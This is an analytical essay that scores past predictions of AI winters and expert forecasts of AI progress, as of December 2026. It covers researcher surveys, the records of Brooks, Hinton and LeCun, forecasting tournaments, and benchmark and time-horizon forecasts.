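In November 2024, several news organizations reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains from larger training runs. This was probably partly true, but developers could also improve their models by training them to reason at length before answering. In 2023, jessicata predicted that language models would still be unable to solve a certain word puzzle, or something close to it, in 2025. She later marked the forecast as false and wrote that she had underestimated the models' progress, "especially from reasoning models". Progress can continue after one method reaches diminishing returns if researchers find another in time.

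OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a bigger advance. Senator mentions that it made larger models look less likely to lead to human-level AI. Two years earlier, the LessWrong author who defined a winter as a halving of investment had given an unimpressive GPT-5 as an example of how a winter might start. But spending on data centers kept rising after the release, and AI made rapid progress in mathematics and other subjects in 2026.

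Senator's own forecast is hard to score. He describes three ways a boom can end: "disillusionment", as with expert systems; "realism", a slow deflation; and "explosion", in which the technology transforms the world as promised. He hopes for a moderate outcome but gives no probabilities, and almost anything that happens would fit one of the three.

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher too young to have worked through the last AI winter, suggested in 2025 that the AI bubble might burst in 2026. By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen sharply, but investment for the year was far above its 2025 level.

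The table shows the status of these warnings as of December 2026. By then, annual investment had not halved and capabilities had not stalled after any of them.

| Author | Date | Claim | Lived memory | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schank | November 2015 | A winter is coming soon | Yes | Failed |
| Pollack | September 2017 | Watson is the first sign of a winter | Yes | Failed |
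| Piekniewski | May 2018 | A winter is well on its way | Partly | Failed |
| Mind Matters | November 2018 | A winter is coming, as in past decades | Not known | Failed |
| thomasnield | December 2018 | A winter in two to five years | Not known | Failed, though investment fell over 40% |
| Marcus | March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Partly | Failed on capabilities; not about funding |
| Eden | Early 2023 | AI is a bubble and won't improve much more | None known | Failed on capabilities; open on funding until 2028 |
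| News reports | November 2024 | Larger training runs bring smaller gains | Not applicable | No stall, but probably right about one method |
| Critics of GPT-5 | August 2025 | Larger models won't reach human-level AI | Mixed | No stall; long-term claim open |
| Chollet | 2025 | The bubble may burst in 2026 | No | Shares fell but investment rose; open until December 31 |

There are too few warnings here to compare veterans of past winters with newcomers, but people clearly don't need to remember a winter to predict one. People who do remember one disagree about what to expect. One reader of Schank's 2015 post had lived through the last winter and was "counting off the days till the next one". A reader of a post by Marcus, who also remembered the late 1980s, thought the slump might be shallow because so much money was now at stake.

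### Early, preventive or wrong?

An early warning can still be useful. Someone who listened to Winston in 1982 or Schank in 1984 had a few years to prepare. But if a winter began in 2027, Schank's 2015 warning would be more than eleven years early, longer than the whole expert-systems boom. Anyone who left the field because of it would have missed most of the progress of the current boom. A person who predicted a winter every year from 1956 would have been right in only one or two years out of 70.

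Some people, such as Drew McDermott, warn of a winter in order to prevent it. They say researchers will lose their funding if they keep exaggerating, so it would be unfair to count the warning as a failure if researchers listened and became more careful. But the exaggeration continued after 2015. One of the predictions that jessicata collected in 2025 gave "zero chance" that machines would still be unable to do all jobs by the end of 2026. The exaggeration has therefore gone on for years without causing the predicted winter.

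John McDermott's 1984 argument may explain why. He thought customers would keep paying for a useful product even if it was worse than they had hoped. This was too optimistic about expert systems, which were expensive to maintain and often did only a small part of a job, but so far it fits language models much better.

Successful warnings are also the ones people remember. The 1984 panel is famous because a winter followed, and people repeat Drew McDermott's worst case more often than his opinion that it was unlikely. Correct forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen get less attention. In one little-known example from 2019, *AI Winter Sets In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged the hype and the heavy losses at Alphabet's AI subsidiary DeepMind but correctly saw "little sign of impending winter".

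### What probability would have been reasonable?

None of the people who warned of a winter between 2015 and 2019 gave a probability. The Gamma-Poisson model offers a comparison. With two winters in the 59 years before 2015, the chance of another starting by the end of 2023 was

1 − (59/67)^2.5 ≈ 27%

The most likely outcome was therefore no winter, and the fact that none came is only weak evidence against a forecast of about one in four. That forecast would have a Brier score of 0.07. But "coming soon" and "well on its way" suggest a much higher probability. If those phrases meant 80 percent, the score would be 0.64.

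Forecasters have rarely given explicit probabilities for a winter. In the spring of 2023, the LessWrong author put the chance that annual investment would halve by 2030 at 5 percent. The model would have given a new winter a probability of about 15 percent if there had been one earlier winter, and 24 percent if there had been two. The outcome won't be settled until the end of 2030. If investment hasn't halved by then, the 5 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.003 and the 24 percent forecast 0.06, where lower is better. If it has, the scores will be 0.90 and 0.58.

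Forecasts of a technical limit can be too pessimistic even when they come from a crowd. At the end of 2019, users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively gave a 58 percent chance that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2025. By 2023 the LessWrong author thought the chance was only a few percent.

For funding, though, 5 percent looks too low. When the author made that forecast, AI investment was already more than halfway through a fall of over 40 percent, and a somewhat deeper fall would have met the definition of a winter. That near miss is a good reason to take warnings about investment seriously, but it doesn't suggest that AI systems will stop improving, because they improved quickly while investment was falling.

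## Whether researchers with long careers forecast differently

Large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 collected respondents' career lengths and their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The answers show no clear link between the two, but hardly any respondents had started their careers before the mid-1990s.

### Career length in three surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 out of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. On average, they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The team then used a regression to estimate how much each of several researcher characteristics mattered when the others stayed the same. One was seniority, the number of years since a researcher had started a PhD.

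The regression used the logarithm of the wait for HLMI, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected wait by e^*b*. The coefficient for seniority was 0.097, which means a researcher one standard deviation more senior than another would expect a wait about 1.10 times as long, or four to five extra years on a wait of 45 years. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.131 and a 95 percent confidence interval from seven years less to 19 years more. The p-value was 0.47, meaning that if seniority made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero nearly half the time.

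This rules out a very large effect of seniority but not a moderate one. The weighting formula for memories predicts that most veterans' forecast dates will be only a few percent later than newcomers', a difference too small for this survey to detect.

The survey did find large differences between regions. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it an even chance within 74. The wording of the questions also affected forecasts. Half the questions fixed a probability and asked for a year, and the other half did the reverse. The first kind led to predicted waits about 29 percent shorter.

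Memories of AI winters passed down to students may not explain the regional gap. The winter of the late 1980s was not worldwide, so American students may have heard more about the dangers of promising too much. But that lesson should also have made Americans more cautious about practical products, and the two regions' forecast dates for automating truck driving differed by less than half a year. Asia also had its own famous disappointment, Japan's Fifth Generation project.

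The later surveys gave similar results for career length. A reader who plotted the 2022 answers against years of experience found little or no correlation, and at most a slight tendency for experienced researchers to give later dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on dates for HLMI. Researchers educated in Asia still gave earlier dates, but only 11 years earlier than everyone else. The overall date had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey, so a year of surprising progress seems to change forecasts more than a long career does.

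### How few veterans the surveys reached

The typical respondent in 2016 was only six years into their career, having started around 2010, just before the present boom. Two-thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. For someone with six years' experience, those halves are roughly 2010 to 2013 and 2013 to 2016, and neither includes a bust.

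By a rough calculation, few respondents could have remembered the late 1980s. If the number of researchers halves with every additional six years of experience, which fits both the median of six years and the average of 8.6 years since starting a PhD, then about 7 percent would have started before 1993. That is about 18 of the 259 people who answered the question about HLMI. Even the most senior quarter would include people who started as late as about 2004.

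The 2023 survey was much larger but probably didn't have many more veterans. The median respondent had spent five years in their main area of research, so by the same method only about one in 64 would have started 30 years earlier, or about 27 of the 1,714 people who gave dates for HLMI. The true number could be higher, because anyone who had changed areas would have reported only part of their career.

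Researchers with longer careers were also less likely to respond. In 2016 the team checked a random sample of people who had not replied and found that they averaged 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for those who had. The team called the difference small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both surveys invited only people who had recently published at leading venues, which excluded most researchers who had retired or left the field.

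The results are more informative if the slump lasted until 2010, as Haigh's account suggests, because about half of the 2016 respondents would then have started their careers during it. If two decades of low interest had made researchers much more pessimistic, this more senior half should have forecast noticeably later dates. But many of them saw only the last few years of the slump, and they worked in machine learning, which was doing better than AI's reputation suggested.

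Seniority is also a poor measure of whether someone remembers an AI winter. A physicist who started a PhD in 1985 and moved into AI in 2014 counts as senior but never worked in AI during a winter. Even if senior and junior researchers forecast clearly different dates, that would not show which group was more accurate.

### Two polls of the AI establishment

Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, are a better group in which to look for veterans, because the society elects established researchers. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh (2017) reports in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 80 replied, including Geoffrey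 Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum and Rodney Brooks.

| Superintelligence will arrive | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

The machine-learning researchers who answered the larger survey a few months later thought an even chance of HLMI was 45 years away. If Etzioni had made them choose one of his four answers, many would have picked "more than 25 years," like the Fellows. The Fellows look more cautious when compared with the same researchers' estimate of a 10 percent chance within nine years.

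That answer covers both 2042 and 2500, and it doesn't show how seriously someone takes the prospect. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about superintelligent AI, chose it. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe objected to Etzioni's conclusion that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. They pointed out that a headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

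The quarter who answered "never" may be the more distinctive group. Only 4 percent gave a similar answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but that survey asked about a much easier target, so the difference can't be attributed to memories of an AI winter.

The Fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive by March 2026. This is weak evidence of skill, because almost everyone else expected the same.

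The second poll was part of a study of the field's future by 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks, Russell and other veterans of the 1980s. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for the study, about a fifth of them students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI as capable as people in all areas. About 62 percent of those who answered a question on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, as in older AI.

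These opinions resemble the veterans' usual warnings, but many of the respondents were students, so the 76 percent does not measure what veterans think. The opinions also aren't tied to a date, and "current approaches" keep changing. If a language model that also searches, runs programs and keeps long-term notes reached human level, people would disagree about whether scaling had succeeded or something new had replaced it.

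Researchers can also doubt a method without doubting that AI will become powerful. Russell called the huge investments in scaling "misplaced", according to TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough*, but he takes the risk of superintelligence seriously. He would count as a pessimist in a survey that covered only scaling, but one that covered only danger might group him with people who expect rapid progress.

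The study's chapters give different accounts of what the winters taught researchers. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter Brooks led, describes people with decades of experience as trying to remain "honest brokers" while newcomers make claims out of line with reality. According to the chapter on ethics and safety, the field learned after the winters to "avoid speculating about the future" and left that to outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The same chapter says that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behavior with statements in ordinary English, a practice that is now routine. Researchers who are good at spotting exaggeration may therefore have little practice at forecasting, and may dismiss some correct forecasts along with the exaggerated ones.

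### Who enters, who stays and who answers

People who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to work in it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes experts' forecasts too early, perhaps by decades, and that the bias is stronger among people who try to build AGI. Those researchers tended to give earlier dates than their colleagues, but AI Impacts accepts that they may also know something the others don't.

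Walsh instead found that experts gave later dates than non-experts. In early 2017, 200 authors from AI conferences gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions by 2061, and 101 robotics experts gave 2065. Readers of a news article about AI gave 2039. If optimists entering the field were the main influence on these dates, the experts' dates should have been earlier than the public's. However, the readers had chosen to open an article about a program that beat top poker players, so they may have been more excited about AI than most people.

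Researchers also choose whether to leave the field. Those who stayed through a slump had to put up with scarce grants and low prestige, so they may have had unusual faith in their work. This self-selection could hide an effect of memory. Suppose that before a bust 100 researchers expect a 30-year wait for human-level AI and another 100 expect a 60-year wait, for an average of 45. The bust makes everyone add ten years, and then a quarter of the optimists and three-quarters of the pessimists leave. The 75 remaining optimists now expect 40 years and the 25 remaining pessimists expect 70, so the average is 47.5. A survey comparing these veterans with newcomers who expected 45 years would find a difference of only two and a half years, although the bust had added ten to everyone's forecast.

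The bias could also go the other way if the most ambitious researchers left for better-paid work and the patient ones stayed. The date of entry matters too, because someone who chose neural networks in 1990 was joining an unfashionable field, while someone who chose them in 2018 could expect a good salary whether or not they believed in human-level AI. These two groups might forecast different dates for human-level AI even if neither knew about the AI winters.

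Enthusiasts may also be more willing to answer surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 64 percent of the people invited from a conference on AGI replied, compared with 31 percent of everyone invited, and the conference group typically gave earlier dates. A veteran who has learned not to speculate might well ignore the invitation.

### Scoring named veterans

Forecasts by individuals avoid some of these problems, because the forecaster's history is known and so are some of the results. To avoid selecting forecasts by how they turned out, this section includes one only if the person was active in AI before 1993, described a specific capability, and gave a date that makes the forecast checkable by December 2026. "Never" counts as a date, since a single success refutes it. These criteria exclude most of what veterans say about AI, including Russell's remarks on scaling.

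Brooks has by far the fullest record. He became a graduate student in AI in January 1976, and on January 1, 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime".

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his 2018 forecasts held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. His judgment seems fair for robotics. He had expected no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. By the middle of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of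 these tasks. He had hoped that governments would foresee the shortage of carers and fund the research.

A forecast such as Brooks's "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so it can only fail by being too pessimistic. This makes his record a good test of whether he underrated progress but a poor test of whether he overrated it. When he says he was too optimistic, he is therefore judging how far away the technology still looks.

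His scoring is also generous in places. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to offer such a service already. Brooks replies that its cars are not truly driverless, because people at a control center sometimes tell them what to do. He has a point, since Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for human help during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. But for another forecast, that such taxis would not reach 50 large cities before 2028, Brooks agreed to count services with remote help. By that looser standard, his 2032 forecast has already failed.

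The forecast most relevant to language models is also debatable. In 2018 Brooks predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. He counts large language models as fulfilling this forecast, though he admits that he had no idea they would be the next big thing and was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning, so he foresaw an important advance without expecting it to come from deep learning.

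Few other veteran researchers have made their forecasts so easy to check. In the AAAI survey, a majority of those who answered the relevant question wanted a public collection of AI predictions, with regular checks on their accuracy.

Hinton made a much bolder forecast. He told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most (Fortune, 2026).

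Hospitals kept hiring radiologists after Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016. In AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton accepts that he spoke too broadly, saying he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

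Employment figures measure adoption, though, not capability. A hospital might need more radiologists even if software read scans better than they did, because radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton has said his five-year forecast was wrong, and his ten-year limit was also wrong if he meant the whole job. If he meant only image reading, the number of jobs can't show whether the limit was wrong. If "completely obvious" meant 95 percent confidence in the five-year date, that forecast's Brier score is 0.90.

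Hinton's forecasts for AI in general were far more cautious at the time. He answered Etzioni's poll of Fellows, in which no respondent expected superintelligence within ten years. In 2023 he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He then gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Fortune (2024) quotes his method, which was to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". His range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can score it yet.

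Yann LeCun, who led the work at Bell Labs on reading handwritten digits, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions about this correctly, so his example was wrong. That doesn't refute his broader argument that text alone gives a poor understanding of the physical world.

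Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, has no forecast that clearly meets the rule. The Decoder notes that a video of Hinton's 2016 talk shows Sutton nodding at the claim about radiologists, but a nod is weak evidence of a forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Correct |
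| Brooks | Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point | Not before 2032 | Failed, if remote help is allowed |
| Brooks | Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Correct |
| Brooks | Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | Correct |
| Brooks | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Date right, but language models are deep learning |
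| Hinton | AI better than radiologists | Within 5 years, or 10 at most | Failed for the whole job |
| LeCun | Text-only model learns that objects move with a table | Never | Failed |

Brooks has the best record, but he also made the most forecasts and chose a cautious format in areas where progress was slow. Counting correct forecasts would therefore exaggerate his advantage over Hinton, whose one scored forecast was unusually bold.

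### The same history, opposite lessons

All four men worked in AI through the late 1980s, and LeCun spent a year of that time in Hinton's laboratory. If living through a winter led people to one view of the future, the four should agree much more than they do.

Part of the explanation is what each was working on. Brooks builds robots, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He has seen many machines work in a tidy demonstration and then fail among stairs, clutter and people. When he watches a video of a humanoid robot in a home, he checks whether the walkways are wide and the family is absent. Expert systems were brittle in a similar way, so he learned this lesson from hardware as well as from history.

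Hinton worked on neural networks during the slump, when most of the field had dismissed them. They later became the dominant approach, so for him the period is evidence that a field can underrate a good method for decades. Someone with that experience has less reason to trust sceptics and more reason to expect a working method to keep improving.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that over the same decades, methods able to use ever more computing power repeatedly beat programs that relied on knowledge researchers had built in. On this reading, expert systems failed because people wrote the rules by hand, and their failure is no reason to doubt systems that learn. Yet in 2025 Sutton argued that language models were a dead end on the way to human-level AI, because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. LeCun also believes in neural networks and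 doubts language models, though for a different reason. Even researchers whose approach succeeded after the last winter therefore disagree about language models.

Brooks and Hinton also forecast different things. Brooks estimates separate speeds for new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming these speeds are the same. He bases his estimates on 42 years of watching the field. Hinton made this mistake in his radiology forecast, when he went from rapid progress in image recognition to advice about how many doctors hospitals should train. His 2023 extrapolation was about what AI would be able to do, and five years of rapid improvement are more relevant to that.

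Brooks's approach has the opposite weakness. Experience of many technologies that took longer than promised is useful for judging household robots, but it gives little warning of the rare one that grows quickly for a decade. He was most surprised between 2018 and 2026 by the growth in total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 to 582, or about 38 percent a year for eight years. He had made no forecast about it and hadn't expected so much growth. Language models also improved through rapid growth, because companies kept multiplying the computing power behind an existing method.

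The forecasts that held up best were about subjects close to the forecaster's own work. Brooks did well on robots in homes and less well on language models. LeCun, whose best-known work was on images, was wrong about what a model could learn from text. Hinton was right for decades about neural networks but wrong about radiologists. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and this one was noticed after the results were known, but it fits Brooks's own rule of not forecasting on subjects he doesn't know. In 2018 he nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would collapse to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the market.

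## Who has forecast AI progress well since 2016

Groups of forecasters who answer the same questions by the same deadline are easier to score than a few veterans who chose their own questions and deadlines. Since 2022, most such groups have underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. Groups with hardly any members who had worked through an AI winter made this mistake too, so memories of a winter can explain only part of it.

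### The milestone dates of 2016

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones and take over several occupations. The table lists eight of these events and the approximate year by which the typical researcher thought each had an even chance of happening.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
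| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | About three years early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time or early |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Open |
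| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Do publishable mathematics routinely and alone | 2060 | Partly reached |

The largest forecasting error so far was about mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best student had scored 90. The last milestone is stricter, because the AI must also choose which theorems to prove. AI has since proved much harder theorems than any in the Putnam, but mathematicians chose the problems.

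So far, a forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2050 can only have been proven wrong by the milestone arriving early. Some milestones with distant dates would therefore have arrived very early even if the researchers had no overall bias. Still, Asterisk judged the dates about right in 2023, and the results in mathematics have since made them look worse.

These errors don't look like caution learned from an AI winter. The researchers expected that within about six years a robot would be able to fold any shop's laundry, and someone who remembered how brittle expert systems were should have expected it to take longer.

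### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and experts together from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

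| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
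| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

In the last row, each answer is scored as a yes-or-no forecast. Both groups did much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. But the four results count as little more than one surprise, because all of them depended on the rapid improvement of language models.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

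Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the medians still didn't clearly beat the formula that continued the recent trend.

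The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The results still count against trusting expert judgment over simple trend extrapolation.

Participants who scored well on these questions held no distinctive views about long-term risks, so their scores help little in deciding whose timeline to believe. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

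### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about what would happen in AI that year. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. In an analysis written with the survey's organizers, Epoch AI reports that 73 percent had some professional or academic experience of AI and that four-fifths of those had five years or less, so only about 15 percent of all respondents had more than five years. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

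| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
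| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were good, though two were easier than they look. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best results to 71.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath, so a well-informed forecaster had less of the rise left to predict. A few participants were also careless enough to predict RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

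Their worst forecast of a test score was for Cybench, where they predicted a rise of 27 points and the actual rise was 47. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggests two causes. Some people focused on how hard the test was and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

The group did no better than chance at forecasting whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median probability given for an increase was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as for answering 50 percent each time.

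Revenue is the most striking miss, because these people were unusually optimistic about AI and still expected only about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the December figure, so the old starting figure explains roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone seems to have expected.

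Participants made the opposite mistake about public concern, which rose much less than they predicted. People immersed in AI may have assumed that others were paying as much attention to it as they were.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone can expect HLMI late because they doubt that test scores mean much, and still predict the scores correctly.

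### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest thing to a continuous record of expert forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They have answered regular surveys since mid-2025, alongside about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

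One of the surveys, which ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025, included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more.

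On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was released fourteen months after the panel's survey closed.

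The experts will probably still get a good score for 2027. Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof released in November 2026 can't meet these conditions before late 2028. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be "no", which would give a 10 percent forecast a Brier score of 0.01.

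The 2030 question is more uncertain. If the institute accepts the proof in time, the 20 percent forecast will score 0.64. If a journal takes until 2029 to publish it, the answer will be "no" and the score will be 0.04, even though AI did the mathematics four years earlier. The institute took more than seven years to award its only previous prize.

Some forecasters had noticed this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent because of the two-year rule. For 2030 he gave 40 percent, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Later reports suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid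 flow. Another company solved one of the other problems instead, but Mayland was right to take the possibility seriously.

Forecasters elsewhere were also cautious. In November 2025, the 230 people who had answered isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) collectively gave a 38 percent chance that it would. In June 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question, which required the AI to work independently and have its proof published in a journal. The Riemann proof might not count, because Alpöge guided much of the work.

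The panel also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because a set had only about fifteen problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers, and the leading models had already solved three different problems between them.

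By the spring of 2026, the panel expected AI to be slightly more important than it had before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers given nine months apart about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely.

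### Forecasts of how long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of three hours succeeds about 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The 50 percent horizon, which METR usually reports first, is longer because it allows more failures.

In the same spring survey, the panel forecast the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that the median expert had predicted by the end of the year happened in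 under three weeks.

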